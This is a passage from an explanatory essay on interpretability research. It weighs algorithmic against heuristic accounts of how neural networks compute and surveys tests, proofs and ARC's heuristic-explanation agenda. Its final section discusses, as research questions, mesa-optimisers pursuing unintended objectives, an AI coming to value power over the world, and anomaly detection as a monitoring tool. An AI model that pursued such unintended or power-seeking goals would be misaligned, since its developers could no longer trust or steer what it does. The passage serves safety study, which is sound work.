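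Even if we knew what every neuron does, we would still need to know how they affect each other. They do so through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress concepts in this stream rather than in MLP neurons, by storing them along nearly perpendicular directions. A neuron that reads one such direction also picks up a little of the others. If Linsefors is right, signals between clean neurons could interfere with one another, and a list of what each neuron does would not predict their combined effect.

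The labels may also depend on the texts used to find them. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and it could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since it rarely touches on the neuron's subject. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) proposes harder material, including nonsense, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that seems to have one function on ordinary web pages could behave differently on such material, and so could the whole network.

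## Tests that can tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics

Descriptions of single neurons fit either picture, so researchers need experiments whose results would differ between the two. If a network runs one algorithm, it handles every input of a given kind with the same steps. Its accuracy should then depend on how many steps a problem takes, and altering an intermediate result should change the answer in a predictable way. If a network adds up narrow rules, its accuracy should depend on how well the rules cover a problem, and damaging one rule should affect only the problems it covers. A third possibility, that the network runs an exact procedure in parallel, complicates nearly every test because such a procedure can produce the results expected of narrow rules.

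### Where the errors fall

A model that works through a problem step by step and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will solve about 90 per cent of ten-step problems and 37 per cent of hundred-step problems. A collection of heuristics should fail on unusual problems, whatever their length. GPT-4's results on shift ciphers fitted both predictions, since its accuracy fell as the shift grew but jumped at the familiar shift of 13.

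Long problems are also rare in training data, so a plot of accuracy against length can't separate the two predictions. A researcher has to compare common and rare problems of the same length. Parallel procedures complicate the test further because their error rate may stay flat as problems get longer, until the network runs out of layers.

The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative than its error rate. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types. Each closing bracket must match the latest opening bracket that is still open. The first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second seemed to attend to the latest bracket at the right depth. When a model got a deeply nested text wrong, it had often attended to a bracket two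 levels too deep or too shallow. That makes sense if the model separates odd depths from even ones clearly but confuses neighbouring even depths. Rules about particular sequences of brackets would give no reason to expect this error.

### Inputs beyond the training range

A network that has fully learned column subtraction should handle numbers longer than any in its training data, while rules tied to particular ranges should stop working outside them. But an algorithm can also fail beyond its training range. The bracket models were trained on nesting up to ten levels deep and became nearly perfect on new arrangements within that limit, but on deeper nesting they closed only about 75 per cent of the tested brackets correctly. Guessing would give 5 per cent, so their method still partly worked. The errors probably arose because the models were never trained to represent depth 11.

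A model's failure outside its training range is therefore weak evidence that it uses heuristics. Success there is stronger evidence that it uses an algorithm, provided the inputs really are new, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the web.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Researchers can also test a model outside its training range by changing the situation instead of the length. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. They took pick-up and drop-off points from real records and computed routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models received only the two end points and a list of compass directions, not the map.

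One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. For new pairs of end points, 96 to 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid. The first model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

A model can make legal moves at a high rate without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. In navigation, if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same onward routes after both. If they reach different places, it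 should identify which onward routes are possible after one but not the other.

They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable by a probe | Routes to one place treated alike | Separating continuations recognised | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
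|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest with imitated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The models look almost identical in the first two columns of results, and only the later columns show how fragile two of them are. A 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn cut the first model's share of valid routes to 69 per cent. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would meet a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

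The researchers then drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They used real streets wherever possible and added false ones only when a route could not be fitted otherwise. The map still contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips by a system with the right map.

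This is good evidence against a single coherent map, but the model could navigate even with a wrong map. When three quarters of its turns were random detours, 74 per cent of its routes were still valid. The experiments also don't show what the models use instead of a coherent map, because all of them except the probe test only outputs.

Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The same approach exposed gaps in older language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21 per cent of the time.

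### Removing parts

If a network follows a step-by-step procedure, switching off one stage should ruin performance on every problem. If it uses many narrow rules, removing one should hurt mainly the problems that fit that rule. Removing Llama's arithmetic neurons hurt some problems more than others, as expected with narrow rules, but removing one check from the exact parallel adder would also do this, even though the adder is an algorithm. Damage to every problem is also ambiguous, because the removed part may only have passed the inputs along.

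A more precise version of the test predicts which wrong answer the model will give. If Llama finds a sum from its remainders, removing the neurons that distinguish odd from even should make it confuse the sum with adjacent numbers, and that is what happened.

The measured damage also depends on the examples used. Friedman and colleagues trained models to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time, keeping only the main directions of the vectors that the head compares. One head seemed to copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75 per cent of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in programming languages the model had not seen. A test on Java alone would have understated how much the model depends on that head.

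### Reuse across tasks

A network with a general procedure could use the same parts for two tasks that need the same calculation. Llama, for example, uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months and hours. Separate sets of rules for each task would suggest heuristics. Shared parts alone are weaker evidence of a general procedure, because many tasks share a last step, such as raising the score of a number token, and a narrow rule can also be useful in several tasks.

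In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in positions on new systems. The researchers compare this with Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from their geometry. They ask whether the model had also found what Isaac Newton added, a law of force that can be reused on other problems.

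The inductive-bias probe tests how a model fills gaps when it has little data. Researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer depended only on a system's physical state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. If the model organises orbits by physical state, the predictions for two orbits in similar states should rise and fall together across the copies. The predictions did not, and the model often treated similar states differently and very different states alike.

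The researchers then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, first in our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor. For a larger test on 10,000 systems, they also provided two true values from each test system, so that the model would not have to guess the masses. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. The correct law is

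F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and none resembled the law. A simple learner that received the true physical state led to the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on piecemeal heuristics. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the model does not use Newton's state to learn new tasks. A network that predicted orbits by an exact geometric procedure, without computing force, would have an algorithm but could still fail this test. The researchers generated the training orbits with such a procedure, by solving Kepler's equation. The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the failure itself, because a formula search gives unstable results when no simple formula fits.

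The follow-up paper *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) still treats the reason for the failure as an open question. The model's design may matter, because a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity in earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite.

Surprisingly, training on Othello did not raise a transformer's score on the same probe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike after the training and 0.71 without it. Othello models trained to output the board itself often produced boards that contained errors but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. These results are compatible with the 99 per cent accuracy of linear probes that read the board, because linear probes detect what a fixed network contains, while the new probe measures what a network uses when it learns a new task. Across five network designs,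 higher scores on the new probe were correlated with better performance on new tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs.

### Swapping intermediate values

None of these tests rules out different internal steps that produce the same outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Distributed alignment search tests the intermediate steps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a more flexible form of activation patching.

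The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named intermediate values, then searches for directions in the network's activity that carry each value. To test a set of directions, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity along those directions from one run to the other, and lets the second run finish. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output when the corresponding values are copied in the same way. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to improve this match, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is the share of these tests in which the network produces the predicted output.

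Directions matter because single neurons often mix values, which a tiny example makes clear. A network receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, the total is 0.60 and the answer is "false". Now try to change p to 1 by copying h₁ from a run where both inputs are 1. The new h₁ is 0.60, the total becomes 1.54, and the answer is still "false", although the algorithm says "true". The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20°. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

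In a large network, the swap takes the form

new activity = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h is the activity in the run being changed, h′ is the activity in the other run, and the columns of R are the learned directions. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. Feucht and colleagues used this method to find where Llama combines "six" with "August". Eight directions were enough for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and sums. They trained the search separately for each task, and it led to the same layer each time. In the original method, the researcher chooses the number of directions. An extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it as well.

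Geiger and colleagues first applied the method to a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Swaps produced the output this algorithm predicts up to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the best search over groups of neurons. A rival algorithm that stores the first object scored about 50 per cent, which is chance.

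The second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. The researchers used BERT, an older Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The results of the swaps matched an algorithm that computes an intermediate value for "the first word implies the second" 100 per cent of the time. But the directions that seemed to hold this value split almost perfectly into one set for each word, so BERT had stored the two words side by side. A later step could have used either a general rule or a table of word pairs to turn them into an answer.

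### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The search above allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if the mapping between activity and intermediate values can be any reversible function. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then work out which input the network received, calculate what the algorithm would do, and produce activity that leads to that answer. A perfect score would therefore reflect the mapping's flexibility rather than how the network computes.

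The problem also arose in practice, on the task of completing sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models with random weights matched the chosen algorithm 100 per cent of the time, although they could not do the task. The mapping failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data, so testing on new inputs can expose this kind of false match.

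Scores from linear mappings tracked the model's improvement during training more closely than scores from nonlinear ones, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. A linear mapping may miss values that the network stores in a more complicated form. It can also find false matches. In the equality task, Geiger and colleagues could not raise the score on small random networks, but they could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

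### Several explanations for one network

Even a strict test may accept several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answers on its own, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also tested two algorithms against the network, and both fitted it perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

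Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logic rules at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four rules.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so many different circuits can fit it. Richer tasks should rule out more of them, but may not rule out enough. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues' results mean that finding a circuit that fits one algorithm does not exclude the others. However, all their candidates were small logic circuits, so they did not show that a compact algorithm and a large bag of heuristics can fit the same network equally well.

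Comparing networks directly avoids the need to choose among interpretations. Sun and Toneva applied their similarity measure to the gift-giving sentences and found average scores of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found different methods in the two families.

### Simplified copies that fail outside the training range

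Researchers often explain a network by studying a simpler copy that gives the same answers. Friedman and colleagues simplified their bracket models by keeping only four dimensions of the vectors that the second layer compares. The copy agreed with the original almost 100 per cent of the time on bracket arrangements seen in training. On new arrangements, the original was nearly perfect but the copy did considerably worse. A researcher who studied only the copy would conclude that the network had learned something cruder than it had.

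Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The researchers forced the second layer to attend only to its top choice, as a cleanly written algorithm would. This copy matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so it was a cleaner algorithm than the one the network was running.

In the code models, the simplified copies lost the most accuracy on closing brackets and repeated names, and less on spaces and common keywords. The copies may keep the strongest signals and discard weaker ones that matter only in unusual cases. So a simplified copy is least reliable for the predictions that depend on a precise procedure.

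### A combination that is hard to pass by accident

A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm would be convincing if it passed these tests together:

1. The researcher names the algorithm's intermediate values in advance and tests at least one rival algorithm that also solves the task.
2. A linear mapping, learned on some inputs, predicts the effect of swaps on names, numbers or lengths left out of the search. The same search fails on a network with random weights.
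3. Values copied from one task into another produce the exact answer that the algorithm predicts.
4. Removing one step produces the particular wrong answers that the algorithm predicts.
5. The algorithm, put in place of the network's own computation, gives the same answers outside the training range, including the same mistakes.

A flexible mapping could pass a swap test on familiar inputs, but we would have no reason to expect it to predict the network's behavior on new inputs or its errors after an ablation. Llama's adder does well on the third and fourth tests. It has not passed the fifth, because its Fourier features have only limited control over the answer. The small modular-addition network passes a version of the fifth test on every possible input, so no larger numbers are left to test it on.

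The bag-of-heuristics view needs equally demanding tests. Rules identified on one set of problems should predict which problems the model gets wrong in another set, and do so better than a compact procedure. The arithmetic rules found in Llama3-8B have not met that standard. Removing them worsened the model's performance as expected, but the number of rules that apply to a problem did not explain the model's errors.

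## What a good explanation looks like when there are many overlapping rules

If a network follows a short procedure, stating the procedure explains its answers. It is less clear what an explanation should contain when thousands of rules contribute to each answer and no short description generates those rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. But they accept that some models may memorise answers or resort to "bags of faulty heuristics".

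Researchers have tried four kinds of explanation that do not require finding a short program: a catalogue of the rules, a copy of the network built from those rules, a graph of what mattered for one answer, and a statistical estimate of how often the rules together give the right answer.

### A catalogue of rules

A catalogue lists each rule with the inputs it covers. Nikankin and colleagues made one by matching arithmetic neurons to a fixed set of rule types. Singh and colleagues automated the process for Othello-GPT by collecting every path in each neuron's decision tree that ends in high activation. The neuron should fire when all the conditions on at least one of these paths hold. They also simplified the wording, so that "E2 is neither theirs nor empty" becomes "E2 is mine". A researcher can enter a pattern, such as an empty square, an opposing disc and one of the player's own discs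 along a diagonal, and get a list of the neurons that should respond to it.

You can know when a neuron fires without knowing what it does. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each neuron's tree detects that the disc on G2 has just changed colour, and examined the top four. Two of them mark G2 as "theirs", as they should after a capture. The other two do something else involving G2.

Some parts of a network may also not fit into a catalogue of rules. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looked for rules that describe features in the attention layers of a language model. Fairly simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but other features were hard to describe concisely.

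The main weakness of listing rules separately is that the list doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer. When rules disagree, the answer depends on how strongly each one fires and which ones tend to fail together, and the list includes neither.

### A model rebuilt from rules

One way to test a catalogue is to replace neurons with the rules that describe them and see whether the network still works. Singh and colleagues did this for neurons whose trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in their activity, starting with one layer and adding more until they had covered all but the last. The network still picked legal moves with high accuracy, and its output probabilities changed little. Performance dropped sharply when they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activity, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these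 neurons contribute.

A tree that asks up to four questions in a row has at most 16 outcomes, so the 913 trees for layer 5 have at most 14,608 in total. A person could check any one tree, but the full set is not a short program.

The rebuild also leaves parts of the computation unexplained. Each tree's questions come from 320 yes-or-no facts about the true board, the latest move and the discs that move turned over. In this test an ordinary program supplied those facts, so the rebuilt neurons didn't have to work out the board, the stage where Othello-GPT seems to rely on approximate rules. (Trees that used the network's own record of the board predicted the neurons' activity about as well.) The original attention heads and the unreplaced neurons were still in place, and they may have made up for some of the trees' errors.

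The trees also miss long patterns. A legal move that captures three discs in a line involves five squares, one more than four questions can check. A copy that matches the network on ordinary games may also fail to match it on other inputs, as Friedman and colleagues found with their simplified bracket models.

### A graph of one answer

A researcher explaining a single answer can ignore every rule that was inactive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs for this purpose, and the findings on 36 + 59 and on the capital of Texas were made with them.

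They first train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. For a particular prompt, they add an error term that makes up the difference between the imitation and the real MLPs, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

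The features become the nodes of the graph, and the contributions become its edges. In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this example has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that favour a certain letter in a certain position, and the paths meet at features that favour "DAG".

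The graph leaves a lot out. When the researchers ran the imitation without error terms, its top choice matched the model's on only 50 per cent of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace where they came from. Because attention is held fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why "National" seems to have almost no influence. They also prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

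The more serious weakness for the dispute over heuristics is that the method may introduce narrow rules of its own. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested it on GPT-2 Small, using prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons in this model that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's graph included one feature that affected the prediction only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another that did so only for 1711. Goodfire notes that some of these features look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons did.

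The second network is trained to use few features at a time, which may split a general comparison into many cases. Goodfire also chose its features from a single prompt, and suggests that pooling many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. A graph full of narrow features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself works by narrow rules.

### Adding up the votes

None of these three formats directly answers the question of how often a set of overlapping rules gets the right answer. Suppose 25 rules vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right on 70 per cent of inputs, and the majority wins. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least 13 are right is

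Σ C(25, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k rules from 25. This comes to about 98 per cent, so a crowd of mediocre rules can be very accurate. The figure depends heavily on the independence, however. In every row of this table, each rule is still right 70 per cent of the time.

| How the mistakes are related | Majority right (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 98.3 |
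| Five groups of five rules, and rules in a group always agree | 83.7 |
| Each rule is right 90% of the time on half the inputs and 50% on the other half | 75.0 |
| All 25 rules always agree | 70.0 |

In the third row, the mistakes of any two rules have a correlation of only 0.19, yet the majority is wrong 14 times as often as in the first row. Adding more rules would not help, because the majority is right only half the time on the harder half of the inputs. If the mistakes were independent, the majority of 101 rules would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

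A perfect list of the 25 rules and their individual accuracies would be the same in all four cases, so a good explanation also has to include how the rules depend on each other.

### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build explanations around such dependencies. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes starting with an estimate that assumes no structure, and revising it whenever someone points some out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the sensible guess unless someone finds a pattern. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation. "Heuristic" here means that the estimate is informal, so a heuristic explanation can describe an exact algorithm.

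Under the default, called the presumption of independence, two quantities are treated as independent unless there is an argument that they are not (*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, 2024). For the 25 rules, this gives a first estimate of 98.3 per cent. If someone then showed that the rules fall into five groups, and that the rules within each group read the same inputs and always agree, the estimate would drop to 83.7 per cent.

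This kind of reasoning is common, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) that no formal system exists for writing down or checking such arguments. They list finding an estimator with the right properties as an open problem.

### Surprise accounting

ARC judges a heuristic explanation by how much surprise it removes, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

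The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is known. The same accounting gives ARC's figure of about 40 bits for its ten-weight network.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit to the explanation's length, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each TRUE falls to about 0.42 bits.

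| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row is a complete explanation because the patterns together make one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true. The third row shows how someone studying a network that looks like a bag of heuristics could dismiss a piece that matters. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so it seems almost worthless until the final piece is in place.

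By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if nothing else has a lower total, and the same should apply to a catalogue of rules. Take a network that gets all 45,451 subtractions of numbers up to 300 right. If the 301 possible answers were equally likely, its correct answers would contain about 374,000 bits of surprise, and a table of them would take the same number of bits. Suppose a catalogue gave each of 3,200 neurons one of a thousand possible labels, taking about 32,000 bits. It would beat the table if it left less than 342,000 bits unexplained. A short procedure would beat both if it described what the network does.

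### Compact proofs

An estimate that presumes the rules make mistakes independently can be wrong, so a proof has to cover every possible arrangement of mistakes. If each of the 25 rules is wrong on 30 per cent of inputs, there are 7.5 wrong votes per input on average. In the worst case, every input with any wrong votes has exactly 13, just enough to win, and the majority is wrong on 7.5/13, or 57.7 per cent, of inputs. Without more information about the rules, a proof therefore can't guarantee more than 42.3 per cent accuracy.

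Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the same trade-off in real networks. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

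The researchers wrote 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy. Three of them show the pattern.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding, just a run on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9 |
| The separate roles of the network's parts, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also, the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2 |

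More understanding made the proofs shorter, because one argument could cover many inputs at once, but it also made the guarantees weaker, because the simple account leaves out details of the network. Among short proofs that treat attention as depending only on size, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks where that was closer to the truth. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by the length of the proof based on it and the strength of the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. Wu and colleagues used it to evaluate the rival accounts of how networks combine permutations.

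The main obstacle is unstructured error. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern plus a small, irregular remainder. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with its simple pattern, they had to assume that the remainders combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that makes the proof long again. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. A network made of thousands of overlapping rules would presumably have far more of these errors.

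ARC supported this work but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to account for every incidental interaction between parts. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the same networks that approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends the approach to networks with random weights. ARC estimated the networks' average output from their weights, without running them on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this sometimes took less than a hundredth of the computation that random testing needed for the same accuracy. But the method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular, complicated dependencies between neurons important, and the estimator would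 need advice about which ones to track. In the example with 25 rules, someone or something would still have to discover that the rules fall into five groups.

### Prediction without understanding

If only an algorithm can read an explanation and produce an estimate from it, we may seem to have given up on understanding. For example, knowing that a vote is right 98.3 per cent of the time does not help anyone see why 158 won over 168. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that help people understand, and they say that compressing data is not enough, since a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand what is in it.

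The reply is that people often need a reliable prediction more than a story they can follow. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an event that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million probability. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this takes about three million tests, while finding the event by random testing would take around 10¹⁸. If the conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A readable list of the three conditions would not distinguish these cases, so someone who understood every entry could still be badly wrong about the risk.

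Another possible use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when something strange happens inside a network. Filan (2023) discussed it in an interview with Mark Xu of ARC. If a network answers by a vote among rules, a detector might learn which combinations of rules normally produce a right answer, and raise an alarm when an unusual combination produces an ordinary-looking answer. This would not require anyone to understand the rules themselves.

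This second use is much less developed. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC wrote in June 2026 that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly set aside for the time being. Prediction has a clearer goal, but nobody has solved the problem of choosing what a limited explanation should cover. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that nothing interesting can be explained until this problem is solved, and that nobody knows how to solve it.

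Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network, and he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

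## What the difference means for AI safety

A central worry in AI safety is that a capable system will pursue an aim its developers did not intend. A goal inside a network could be one stored objective that the rest of its reasoning serves, or the combined effect of many separate tendencies. A system that reasons towards one objective could find ways around new obstacles, while a system with a fixed set of tendencies might not.

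### Having a goal and behaving as if one had it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

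Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. The network it finds may sometimes run a search too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective. Training favours networks only for producing outputs that score well, and different objectives can lead to the same outputs.

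Suppose a network is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second network would still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door. A network that had only learned which way to turn in familiar-looking corridors would be more likely to get lost.

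Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap. They expect a system that searches to behave more as if it were coherently pursuing a goal, but they admit in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal.

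### Many small values, and whether they merge

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes values without a single objective. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, which creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Filan interviewed Pope in 2023 about whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one thing or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

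In the maze, one shard might steer the network towards red things, another towards door shapes and a third towards unexplored corridors. In every training maze, they would all favour the same route. In the new maze they would favour different routes, and the network's path would depend on their relative strength. Shards resemble a bag of heuristics for choosing actions, but a shard may be more elaborate than a single rule because it can also influence which plan a system adopts.

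In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) is broadly sympathetic to this picture but doubts that the values would stay scattered. An agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about total welfare. An AI that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value "gaining power over the world". Merging values this way would sometimes be harmless or good, for example if obedience and human morality became "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting".

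Ngo calls the idea "grokking values". One weakness of the comparison is that modular addition has one correct rule that explains all the examples, whereas a set of values can be summarised in many ways that disagree about new cases. Another is that the networks in the grokking experiments gave up memorised answers, not rules that already worked well.

Ngo accepts that the idea is speculative and names two forces that work against it. One is conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values, which may be stronger in AI systems than in people because large networks have less need to economise. The other is value concretisation. If an AI that values acquiring resources gets further training in which money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money.

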